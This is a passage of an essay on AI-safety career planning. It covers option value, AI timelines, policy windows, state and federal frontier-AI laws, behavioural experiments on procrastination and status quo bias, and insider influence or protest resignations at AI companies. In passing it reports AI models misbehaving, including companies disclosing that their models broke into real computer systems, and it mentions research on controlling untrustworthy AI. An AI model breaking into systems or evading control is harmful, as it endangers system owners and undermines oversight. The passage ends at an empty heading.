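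People at DeepMind still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. A PhD that gives a student practice in those tasks should hold its value longer than a programming course. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a machine learning conference keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, a Princeton computer scientist argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put researchers out of work, and that now is the best time to build skills that complement AI. But Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, expects its Claude models to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happens, good research judgement may not stay scarce for long either.

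Some people at 80,000 Hours think the time for preparation is over. Rodriguez passes on a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders. If someone has one year left to be useful and needs three months to change jobs, she can do nine months of useful work, and waiting another month loses her 11% of that. The figure depends heavily on the one-year limit, and with five years left it would be less than 2%.

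### What later researchers will know

People who start later will know more about the systems they are trying to make safe, which was one of Lawsen's replies to Todd. If the field grows by 10% a year, better knowledge would need to make a year's work a decade from now 2.6 times as useful to offset that growth.

The gain may have been larger in the past. Todd admits 80,000 Hours did not foresee how good language models would become, so a researcher in 2014 had to reason about AI systems without knowing what kind they would be. He also says the field used to be short of people for high-level conceptual work and now mostly needs engineers. Researchers in 2026 can study real incidents of models misbehaving, which nobody could do in 2014.

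Researchers probably gain less by waiting now than they used to. If AGI arrives within a few years, it will probably resemble today's models, which they can already study. If it arrives much later and works differently, they have more to gain by waiting. Lawsen's reply is therefore strongest if timelines are long, when a delay also does less harm. It gives the graduate little reason to put off research that she expects to matter by 2030.

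### Kingdon's policy windows

A policy window is a limited period in which people can change a law or rule. The political scientist John Kingdon set out the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. Kingdon wanted to know why Congress and the White House suddenly take up some subjects after ignoring them for years.

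The answer was that three things have to come together:

- **Problems.** Officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a worrying statistic.
- **Policies.** Specialists discuss and revise proposals, often for years. Those that survive tend to be practical, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them.
- **Politics.** Elections, public opinion and pressure from organised groups change what politicians are willing to do.

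Kingdon called problems, policy proposals and politics "streams" because each develops largely on its own. A window opens when a new problem or a political change gives supporters of an existing proposal a chance to connect it to the other two streams. Kingdon called people who spend their time and reputation making that connection "policy entrepreneurs". Some windows open on a schedule, as with budgets and the renewal of expiring programmes, while others follow a crisis.

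Chances to change policy tend to close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or may have tried and failed and not want to try again. Public attention moves on, or the officials who created the chance leave their posts. A chance can also pass because nobody has a workable proposal ready. People who start writing one after the chance appears are often too late, so much of the useful work happens beforehand, when advocates get officials used to ideas those officials are not yet ready to adopt.

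Kingdon's theory is better at explaining past policy windows than at predicting the next one. It is useful to the graduate because it separates two kinds of preparation. She can help write proposals, which she could do from a non-profit, or get into a position to act on them, which usually takes longer.

### Three state laws

California enacted a law on frontier AI on its second attempt. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to make the developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In their final report, in June 2025, the experts favoured making companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to include such requirements, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026 the law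 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and has protected whistleblowers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

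Much of this fits Kingdon's account. Wiener and the groups supporting the California bill already had a proposal when the veto came, and they learned from the experts' report which version the governor might accept. But the second chance came within a year, sooner after a defeat than Kingdon's account would suggest, and governors in three states signed laws over about ten months. Someone who began a two-year master's degree in September 2024 to prepare for the next bill would have missed California and New York, and would have graduated just as Illinois was finishing its law.

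The people with influence had taken very different amounts of time to gain it. Wiener had been in the state senate for nearly eight years when Newsom vetoed the first bill. The leaders of the expert group had decades of experience. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, had a background in computer science and had held office for only about two and a half years when it passed. Advocacy was an even quicker route. Encode, which campaigned for SB 53, began in 2020 as a student group whose founder was 15.

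The graduate could therefore have joined an advocacy group in time for any of these laws, but could not have become one of the experts whom Newsom consulted. Todd thinks people can often move into policy work within a year, and Rashida Polk went from nursing to congressional hearings in two years. Those timelines are for junior jobs, in which people draft and advise. Legislators and governors made the final decisions, and in New York the governor's staff and the companies' lobbyists had another chance to change the bill during the six months between the vote and the signature.

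Passing a law also creates new work. By 2028, Illinois will need people who can audit a frontier developer, and someone who starts learning how in early 2027 should be ready in time. Kingdon wrote mainly about how subjects reach the agenda, so anyone who uses his theory to plan a career may overlook the years after a law passes, when officials decide what counts as an adequate audit or a reportable incident.

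### A new Congress

Federal law on frontier AI is still open to influence. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating it (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

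Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the old Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, which is a formality if they still want it. The new Congress then has two years. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin (2026) thinks these may be the two most important years for AI ever. Democrats will have at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They will need four more senators to get past a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible for an AI bill. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives, which is much harder.

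Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance. Large majorities in both parties would probably support making companies protect their models from theft and tightening export controls on chips. Supporters could also attach AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Kingdon thought people could predict windows of this kind, and staff who already know which bill is advancing and whom to call are better placed to use them. A graduate who took a junior post in January 2027 might know that by 2028, in time for the second half of this Congress but not the first.

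Even a law that passes may take effect late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. A later law can also undo an earlier one. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than passing nothing. The three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, but people who worked on SB 53 cannot assume their success will last.

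### How many windows a junior official may see

Chances to influence federal policy are most likely to open at certain times, and the start of a presidential term is one of them because it brings new appointees and priorities. Earlier in 2026, Ord divided Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for transformative AI by presidential term. The first column of figures below is Ord's, and the other two are calculated from it.

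| Presidential term | Chance that AI arrives during it | Chance that the term begins before AI arrives | Chance that AI arrives during it, if it has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 24% | – |

On these figures, a person who enters government now has a 72% chance of seeing at least one new term begin before transformative AI arrives, but only a 37% chance of seeing two. If she reaches a useful post in two years, she is ready for the first, but if it takes six, she has to wait for the second, and her chance of being in time falls by about half.

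According to the last column, if AI has not arrived by January 2029, there is about an even chance that it will arrive in the following four years. An official who spends that term earning promotion for the next one is taking a large risk that AI will arrive before she uses the influence she has.

These numbers are already out of date. Under the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who work with Kokotajlo, the chance that the next term begins before AI can automate all white-collar work is at most 65%, and may be below 35%. Under Ord's forecast, the chance that the next term begins before transformative AI arrives is above 80%. For someone who would need several years to become useful in government, this disagreement matters more than almost anything she could learn about the job.

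Counting by presidential term may also understate her chances, because events open policy windows too, and fast progress in AI produces more events. The Indian Express links Anthropic's call for a voluntary slowdown to a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents earlier in 2026. If timelines are short, an official may have fewer years but more windows in each, although she will have less time to prepare for any of them.

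### Preparing for a window that has not opened

Some of the most important chances for influence may still be years away. Todd thinks an agreement to pause AI development is very unlikely under the current administration, but could become feasible within a few years, once people are more alarmed and perhaps a new president is in office. Todd would want China included, and argues that China has more reason than the United States to accept because it is behind.

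A government could enforce such a pause only if it already knew where companies were training large models. Todd therefore values work now on tracking computing power and on a way to switch a lot of it off quickly. This work is like research that has to happen in sequence. If officials start building a tracking system only when leaders are ready to sign, the opportunity may pass before the system works. A possible later opportunity is therefore a reason to start some policy work early.

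In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which describes year by year, up to 2040, what the group thinks the United States should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan depends on a joint system of AI regulation with China. In the plan's scenario, the American government seeks this system in the late 2020s, after several frightening advances in AI. More than a dozen supplements cover how to carry out the plan. In Kingdon's terms, the group has a proposal ready and is waiting for the politics to change.

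A plan still needs people in government who understand it. Todd's impression is that few people in Washington follow even the best-known measurements of AI progress. A committee staffer with some technical training can get a proposal to a senator in the week when it matters, while an outsider may still be trying to get a meeting. Forethought similarly argues that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is worth more if AI comes in 2035 or 2045, because they then have time to rise to higher office.

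Later chances to influence policy could also be worse. Ord warns that if many years pass without the changes predicted by people worried about AI, politicians may regard those people as discredited. But high unemployment caused by AI could make strong regulation popular. A junior official cannot control which happens, but she can avoid staking her reputation on the changes coming in a particular year.

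Whether preparation is worth it depends on how much more an insider can contribute. Suppose the graduate would give up 2 units of research by spending two years in a junior government post. She thinks that if AI has not arrived by January 2029, there is a 50% chance that the new administration will seriously consider limits on AI. If it does, she could contribute 10 units from inside government but only 2 from outside, a difference of 8. If there is a 72% chance that the new term begins before AI arrives, the post adds 0.72 × 0.5 × 8, or about 2.9 units, which is more than the 2 she gives up. If the chance is 35%, the post adds only 1.4 units, which is less.

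Both results assume that she is still in government in 2029 and willing to press the case. Even on the more favourable forecast, the post is worth taking only if the chance of that is at least 69%.

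## Why people keep options and do not use them

The 20% chance of use in the graduate's first calculation was only a guess, and the chance had to be at least a third for the software job to be worth taking. If it were 5%, moving to the government post would have to gain her about 67 units, instead of 10, to justify taking the software job first.

Most experiments on how people treat their options involve small things, such as a slice of cake or a poster. These are very different from careers, but researchers can hand out cake vouchers at random, so differences in behavior probably come from the voucher and not from the kind of person who wanted it. People choose their own jobs, so evidence about careers nearly always mixes the effects of a job with differences between the people who choose different jobs.

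### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people play a computer game for money. Each player had 100 clicks and a choice of three doors. A click inside any room paid 3 cents on average, while a click on a door moved the player to another room and paid nothing. Some players could always use every door, but for the others a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and vanished for good if they ignored it for 15 clicks. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 for the rest, and gave up 14% of what they could have earned, compared with 8%.

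Some of this switching was sensible, because the players didn't know that the rooms paid equally well. In later experiments, Shin and Ariely told some players that the average payment was the same in every room, charged others 3 cents per switch, and let others bring back a vanished door. The extra switching persisted every time. Players who could restore any door for free still switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never vanished, although a rational player would treat the two games as identical. Shin and Ariely concluded that people were mainly trying to avoid a loss rather than to stay flexible.

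Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) reproduced the basic result in *Foraging for Alternatives*, which set the game in imaginary casinos. Among 63 students, the threat of losing a room raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The researchers also let the students believe that machines in some casinos paid less the longer a player stayed, and that machines in others paid more. Students switched most when they expected their current machine to get worse. The researchers argue that keeping options open can be a sensible habit because it protects people whose current source of income may run out.

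People get better at most jobs with practice, so most jobs are more like the machines that pay more over time. That is a reason to let some alternatives go. But a researcher whose whole approach may be out of date in two years has good reason to keep an alternative open.

Independent replication is especially welcome here because another of Ariely's papers is in serious doubt. That paper, written with Klaus Wertenbroch, was about whether deadlines help people finish their work. The researchers behind Data Colada, a blog that examines suspect data in behavioural science, concluded that someone had tampered with the data in both of its main studies. Ariely has argued that the files they examined may not be the actual data. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated one of the two studies and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance.

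The door games are better evidence about the holding cost of an option than about the chance of using it. Players gave up too much to keep doors they had little reason to want, but in the casino version they were about as good at finding the better rooms whether or not those rooms could close. If people treat careers the same way, the graduate is likely to give up too much for an option that is about to disappear. She should be a little suspicious if a PhD place seems most attractive in the week before the offer lapses.

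### More time and less use

In the economists' models, extra time never lowers an option's value. Someone who never forgets or puts things off should be more likely to complete a task if she has longer to do it, but real people are often less likely to complete a task when they have more time.

In *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, Shu and Gneezy (2010) gave 64 undergraduates certificates for cake, half valid for three weeks and half for two months. Ten of the 32 students with three-week certificates used them, compared with two of the 32 with two-month certificates, although people usually expect to be more likely to do something if they have longer to do it. The groups were small, so the true gap could be much narrower, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

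The students therefore had a 31% or 6% chance of claiming a treat that somebody else had paid for, depending on the deadline. People forget a slice of cake more easily than a career plan, but changing careers is much harder than eating cake, and a career plan has no set deadline.

People can put off a move for years even when they sincerely intend to make it. Suppose that changing jobs would take the graduate 3 units of effort, and that each year of delay loses 1 unit of impact. She weighs effort twice as heavily when she has to make it now. Moving this year therefore feels like losing 6 units, while moving next year feels like losing 4, which is 3 for the effort and 1 for the delay. She decides to wait, but a year later the comparison is the same, so she waits again. After five years she has lost 5 units of impact to avoid 3 units of effort. If this were her last chance to move, and staying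 would lose her 10 units in all, she would move at once, because 10 is more than 6.

People also wait for an occasion that is good enough. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Shu and Sharif on things people consider special. Owners of special bottles of wine, which cost $93 on average, kept them for about two years. Golfers said that a box of expensive balls lasted them a year, while a box of ordinary ones lasted four to six months. These are self-reports about minor luxuries, but something similar may happen with credentials. Someone who spent six years on a PhD may turn down several useful jobs because none seems worthy of it.

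When researchers asked people to do a task that would benefit a charity, the response was highest with no deadline, lower with a one-week deadline and lowest with a one-month deadline. The researchers think a long deadline may suggest that a task is not urgent. But in 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found that people were less likely to do a task that benefited themselves if it had no deadline. A move into AI safety is partly for others and partly for oneself, so we can't tell from either result what the graduate would do.

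People do not necessarily solve the problem by noticing it. Bisin and Hyndman (2019) found in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* that many students wanted to set deadlines for themselves, but that the deadlines did not make them complete more of their tasks.

### Attachment to the present job

Having an option can change how people feel about what they already have. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to print photographs and then let each keep one of two prints. Some could swap it during the next few days, while for others the decision was final. Those who couldn't swap grew fonder of their print than those who could. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected no difference.

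A second experiment used art posters. Students whose choice was final moved their poster up by about 0.7 of a place in a ranking of nine, while those who could exchange theirs hardly changed its ranking. Yet when 89 other students read about the two arrangements, 66% preferred the one that let them change their minds. The groups were small, with 25 students in the main photography comparison and 29 in the poster one. *Reversible decisions* (2013) suggests that when people can still change their minds, the option they rejected looks better to them and the one they chose looks worse.

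Only one of the photography students who could swap prints did so, but this is weak evidence of inertia because most had presumably kept the print they liked better. The experiments are more useful as evidence about attachment. If the graduate thinks of the software job as temporary, she may enjoy it less but find it easier to leave. Once she stops thinking about leaving, she may like the job more without learning anything new about it, and she could easily mistake this for evidence that she belongs there.

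People also tend to stick with an arrangement simply because they already have it. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser first demonstrated this "status quo bias" experimentally in 1988. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four of their decision problems in two experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, and found strong support for the bias in three, including a choice between college jobs. The choices were hypothetical, so participants had no colleagues to disappoint and no house to sell. The bias is probably stronger with a real job, though people also think harder about real jobs.

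In a study the economist Steven Levitt published in 2021, people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, tossed a virtual coin on a website. Those whose coin landed on making the change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier, on average, than those whose coin landed on staying as they were. Because the tosses were random, the difference can't be due to happier people choosing to change.

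Levitt's result suggests that people who are torn about a big change are too slow to make it. Of these experiments, it is the most useful to the graduate, because the decisions mattered and some were about jobs. But the participants had all sought help with a decision, so the study provides no evidence about people who have stopped considering a move. It also relied on self-reported happiness, and a person may be happier after quitting a job without doing any more good.

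### Spending and new standards

The journalist Simon van Teutem turned down offers from McKinsey and Morgan Stanley at 22 and spent three years finding out why other people accept such offers. *The Bermuda Triangle of Talent* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports on his interviews with 212 bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. By his account, most of them were initially attracted by status and "the illusion of infinite choice" rather than by the salary. The graduate's friends are making a similar argument.

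One interviewee, whom van Teutem calls Hunter McCoy, wanted to work in politics or at a think tank. He first joined a law firm, intending to stay two or three years to pay off his student loans, and planned to leave once he had a certain amount of money. But the people around him were always richer, and the amount rose with each bonus and each new title. He took on a mortgage, then paid for renovations. In his mid-forties he was still at the firm and still planning to leave. By then he wanted to buy his children a house, partly to make up for having seen so little of them.

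Rising spending delays an exit because it increases the savings a person needs and reduces what she can save each year. Suppose the graduate takes home $100,000 a year and wants two years' living costs in the bank before she leaves. If she spends $50,000 a year, she needs $100,000 and can save it in two years. If her spending rises to $80,000, she needs $160,000 but saves only $20,000 a year, so it takes her eight years. She would also have to live on less to take any non-profit job that pays under $80,000 after tax.

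Her idea of a good career may change too. Her colleagues at the non-profit would admire someone who found a dangerous flaw in a model, but those at the software company may admire whoever gets promoted fastest. After five years of hearing about promotions, she may care about them more than she expected. Desai made a similar point about ambition in The Harvard Crimson. Van Teutem told Fortune that people think they can trust themselves with such decisions, but "you may not be the same person three years later".

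McCoy's story shows how someone can get stuck, but not how often it happens. Roytburg writes that most people believe they can leave after two or three years and that very few do, but gives no figures. Van Teutem interviewed people from interns to partners in these professions, and someone who left after two years to join a charity would be harder to find in such a group. Todd has met many people who learned a lot in consulting or finance and then moved on, but people who ask 80,000 Hours for advice are unusually likely to want to leave. To find out how often people leave, someone would have to track every graduate in a group who all said on their first day that they planned to.

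### How much commitment fades

Value drift is a gradual change in a person's aims or commitment, often towards those of the people around them. Adekoya, Tan and Michael B., in a critique of the advice to build career capital, call the danger significant and neglected. Someone who takes a job outside effective altruism to do more good later may change her aim in the meantime. Even if she doesn't, she may switch back late or not at all, because it is hard to tell when to move and moving always involves some risk. Adekoya and colleagues mention several estimates of value drift but list its size among the questions that need more research.

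Many people are taking this risk. In the 2020 survey of the effective altruism community, which Adekoya and colleagues cite, about twice as many members prioritized career capital as prioritized immediate impact.

Even slow drift matters over a long preparation. Suppose a person has a 5% chance each year of permanently losing interest in AI safety. The chance that she still cares is 77% after five years and 60% after ten. In the rule for delays, drift adds directly to the hazard rate. A six-year PhD would have to multiply her impact by about 1.35 to make up for drift alone. It would need the same multiplier if she never drifted and the median date for AI were 2040. With both risks, it would need a multiplier of 1.8. This holds even if she would have lost interest just as quickly in a safety job, because she would have done some useful work there first.

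The rate at which people drift away is hard to measure. A survey of a community mostly reaches people who still read its emails, so it misses many of those who have left. A list of early members would be better, as long as it wasn't compiled from memory. But someone can leave the community and still share its aims. A congressional staffer who works on AI bills but hasn't been to an effective altruism event for years would be counted as having drifted away.

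Records of pledges to give money are also a poor guide to whether people carry out career plans. Giving What We Can has 10,000 members, but that figure doesn't show how many of the early ones still give. Even a perfect record of donations would be weak evidence about job changes, because a donor with a standing order keeps giving if she does nothing, while a person who plans to leave a corporate job has to act. The share of donors who keep their pledge therefore probably overstates the share of career planners who would follow through on their plans.

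People who went into industry may have been less committed to safety from the start than people who went straight into safety work. If more of them have lost interest five years later, the job may not be the cause. A fairer test of the job's effect would compare people who had both kinds of offer, ideally where something close to chance decided which one they took.

Time outside the field can also help people stay committed. Adekoya and colleagues point out that jobs at effective altruist organisations have been hard to get, and that the search has left some people frustrated. These job seekers may stay in touch instead of giving up on effective altruism if their friends treat a corporate job as a worthwhile way to build skills. For someone who has had several rejections, a few years in industry might reduce the risk of drift.

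### Sensible changes of mind

Some people who planned to move and then stayed were right to stay. The graduate might learn at the software company that she is a mediocre researcher but an excellent manager of large engineering teams, and that no safety organisation needs a manager like that. Or she might read more about AI risk and decide that the arguments are weaker than she had thought.

In the career formula, a sensible change of mind lowers the chance that switching turns out better, while inertia lowers the chance of use. Of the 100 people in the earlier example, 30 ought to have moved and only 6 did. If 12 of the other 24 had learned something that made staying the better choice, only 18 people ought to have moved, and the chance of use would be one in three instead of one in five. The option would still be worth −0.4, because the same six people move and gain the same amount. But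 if everyone had the resolve to move when they ought to, that would add an average of only 1.2 units per person, instead of 2.4.

A good reason for staying in a job is difficult for other people to tell from an excuse, and often for the person staying too. One reader of Adekoya and colleagues' article imagined someone with a six-figure salary in a technology company who decides to stay and donate, instead of "jumping through hoops and changing careers". That could be the right decision, since a good engineer may be able to pay for another person's research, or it could be a comfortable excuse. It is at least easy to check whether the engineer is donating the money.

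The timing of a change of mind is informative too. The graduate has more reason to be suspicious of doubts about the case for AI safety that begin in the month she signs for a mortgage than of doubts that follow a new result about how models behave, which her earlier self would probably have taken seriously. The suspicious doubts may still be right, since people can reach a correct conclusion at a convenient moment. But Gilbert and Ebert's students grew fonder of posters they could not return, which suggests that a growing liking for a job is weak evidence in its favour once leaving has become difficult.

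Staying in AI safety is not proof of good judgement. A researcher whose project has stopped being useful may remain because she likes her colleagues and has never applied for anything else, and any measure of retention would still count her as a success.

People do move from other careers into AI safety and policy, sometimes quickly. Rashida Polk, the former nurse, had help from a fellowship set up for such moves. When Anthropic moved staff to safety and security work, it made the decision and arranged the new jobs, so nobody had to search for an opening or go without pay. These examples don't show what proportion of people would move on their own, but they do suggest that the chance of someone using an option depends on the size of the obstacles as well as on character. The graduate's 20% therefore reflects her situation as well as her character.

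### When the move depends on being hired

A person can decide to move, apply for jobs and get none of them. A 2025 model of mid-career moves into AI safety uses the example of Alice, an imaginary software engineer in her mid-thirties who has saved enough for six months of unpaid leave. If she finds nothing, she will have used up $25,000 that she could have donated.

Suppose she sends 12 applications in that time, at a cost of about $2,080 each. Counting pay, donations and impact together, a safety job would be worth $22,000 a year more to her than her present job, and the advantage would last three years, for a total of $66,000. Each application is then worth sending if it has at least a 3.2% chance of success. At exactly 3.2%, the chance that at least one of the 12 succeeds is 32%, so a search can be just worth making even if it fails about two times out of three. If each application has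 a 5% chance, she will still probably fail, but she gains about $11,000 on average by trying.

This calculation assumes that the applications are independent, which is too optimistic because a weakness that puts off one employer will often put off the next. It also assumes that she can return to her old job. Not everyone can safely assume that in late 2026, when white-collar employment is lower than it was three years earlier.

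The calculation also credits Alice with everything she would do in the new job, although somebody else would have taken it if she had not applied. She adds only the difference between her work and theirs. If the candidates are fairly similar, that difference is too small to make up for the lost pay and donations, and the model implies that someone in her position would usually do more good by donating. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, the field gains a great deal by finding them, even though most people who try will fail. Nobody has published the data on success rates and candidates' abilities that would show which case is closer to the truth. Organisations that encourage people to apply have little incentive to collect this data, since the applicants lose the most when they fail.

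Alice did everything she could before the employers refused her, so the refusal does not count as a failure to use her option. In the career formula, the chance of a refusal belongs in the first term, the chance that the option is still open. Leaving it out makes an option look much better than it is. If the government post has a 60% chance of still existing in five years, but the graduate would have only a one-in-three chance of getting it, the first term is 20%, which is too low for the option to do better than break even.

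People are also less likely to apply when they expect to be refused. Someone who thinks she has a 1% chance with each application is right not to spend her savings on a search, though her friends may see this as inertia. Someone else may stay where she is because she thinks her chance is 1% when it is 5%. An employer's honest opinion of their chances might help both of them in a way that more resolve would not.

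Some exits don't require anyone's permission. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 after a decade there to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and famous, and did not need a new employer. A younger engineer with savings can resign just as freely, but to do research at a safety organisation, she has to persuade one to take her.

The graduate already has an offer from the non-profit and could start next month. If she declines it and wants the job in five years, she will have to apply again and compete with whoever else is looking. She may be a stronger candidate by then, and the non-profit may be larger. But by declining she gives up an option she can certainly use and only gets the chance to apply for another. If she then searches for six months without success, she will also have spent the savings she would need for a second attempt.

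## Jobs at AI companies taken for the sake of later influence

The graduate's friends suggested a job at a frontier AI company, which would give her four options. She could sway a decision at a critical moment, resign in protest, warn the public or a regulator, or take her skills and savings elsewhere. The job is worth less than the sum of the four options' values, because using one can end another. Someone who resigns in protest, for example, will not be there to sway the next decision.

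Some people take such a job for the work itself. Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution that these companies are among the best places for technical safety research, partly because researchers there can take an idea all the way into a product. A person who would do her best research at a company gives up little or nothing by holding the options, and can treat them as a bonus. The options matter most to someone who would do more good elsewhere this year but takes the job for what she might do later.

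### Swaying a decision

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, made the best-known case for insiders in January 2025. *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical company that is rushing and takes few precautions, but employs ten people who are very worried about safety. Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution that the easiest ways to reduce risk are still available at such a company, so the first few people who look for them might make it a lot safer, even if it stays far from safe.

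The graduate can use this option only if she is at the company when the decision comes up, her managers trust her enough to listen, and she still disagrees with them. She could lose it if she quits, if the company reorganises, or if she objects so often that people stop inviting her to meetings. Using it mainly loses her some goodwill, so she can use it more than once if she is careful about when she objects.

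Staying long enough to influence a critical decision may be the hardest part. Todd thinks most people who disagree with a company's mission quit within a couple of years. If half of them leave every two years, only 25% of those who join now will still be there for a decision four years away. If 40% of those who remain speak up and are persuasive, they make up 10% of the people who joined.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, reached a similar figure using different evidence. She predicted that at most one in ten safety-minded researchers who join an AI company will keep their aims and make a difference. She had once studied whether people who care about wild animals should take jobs in American environmental agencies and wait for a chance to help. After some interviews and a look at historical cases, she concluded that most would absorb the agency's values before the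 chance came, and that even fairly senior officials had little discretion.

Another forum user replied that many effective altruists had gone into finance to earn money for charity, and guessed that far more than 10% had kept their values. Neither user had data. Keeping those values may be harder at an AI company, because its plans may directly conflict with an employee's aims, while a bank's aims are mostly unrelated to them.

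If Elmore's figure is right and ten people join, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them makes a difference. That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes their chances are independent, when they have the same colleagues and own shares in the same company. A safety-minded recruit probably adds most at a company that has hardly any such people, since the easy opportunities are taken first, but she would also find it hardest to stay there.

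Outsiders seldom learn that someone has used this option. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, according to the law firm Fladgate's newsletter, *AI Round-Up* (2026). Employees may have argued for the cancellation for weeks, or executives may have decided on it alone. Outsiders can't distinguish someone who quietly persuades her managers from someone who has stopped trying. One participant in the forum discussion *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs* thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence that worried staff would have at a careless company. The public evidence can't settle this, because it mostly concerns people who left.

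### Resigning in protest

Nobody needs permission to resign, so the graduate keeps this option for as long as she can afford to leave and still wants to. She can resign only once from each company, and her resignation has influence only if people notice it.

In spring 2024, many safety-focused employees left OpenAI, including some very senior ones. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone about to join a frontier company's safety team, says these employees had pressed for safety internally but lost confidence in the leadership's commitment to it. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control AI smarter than people, said publicly that safety had lost out to products. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

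Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, also left OpenAI that spring. The company was asking departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry in May, OpenAI dropped the practice and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept his.

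Kokotajlo's refusal helped change a rule about what former staff could say. Any effect on how OpenAI trained or released its models is harder to identify. But he kept his freedom to speak, and in September 2026 NPR asked him how AI might take over (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*).

Jacob Coxon had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Four days later, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

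Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and needed six for any of them to vest. He still had shares in OpenAI, so he was not risking everything he owned. In November he promised to donate the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, after people mocked him for saying that he liked money. AFP's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that the attention had taken a toll on him, though he said he felt fine.

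It is unclear how much difference Coxon made. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that, a day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the world was unprepared for AI's rapid rise and that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Over the summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. The companies might well have called for a slowdown that autumn without Coxon, though probably not all on the same Saturday.

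A colleague's departure suggests how much luck and timing matter. Joe Benton, Coxon's former mathematics olympiad teammate, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR and later posted a similar warning. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a long Hindustan Times profile of Coxon, mentions him in passing. Someone who plans to resign in protest should expect a response more like the one Benton got.

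The effect on what companies do may also be smaller than the effect on what they say. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would start training its next flagship model at least six weeks late. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was meant to strengthen safeguards and was not a response to any incident, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the company had gone public in the largest stock-market flotation in history.

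Few people would have predicted that Coxon would leave. The Hindustan Times profile quotes a former colleague who thought him a "normal researcher", and a friend who had tried and failed to talk him out of training models. Coxon had assumed that governments would slow things down if necessary. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he moved to safety research at Anthropic a week before he resigned, but the move did not relieve his sense of doom. His case fits the possibility that some people who ignore milder reasons to leave will act when the stakes seem high enough, but it is only one case, and nobody has counted the people who felt the same and stayed.

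### Warning the public or a regulator

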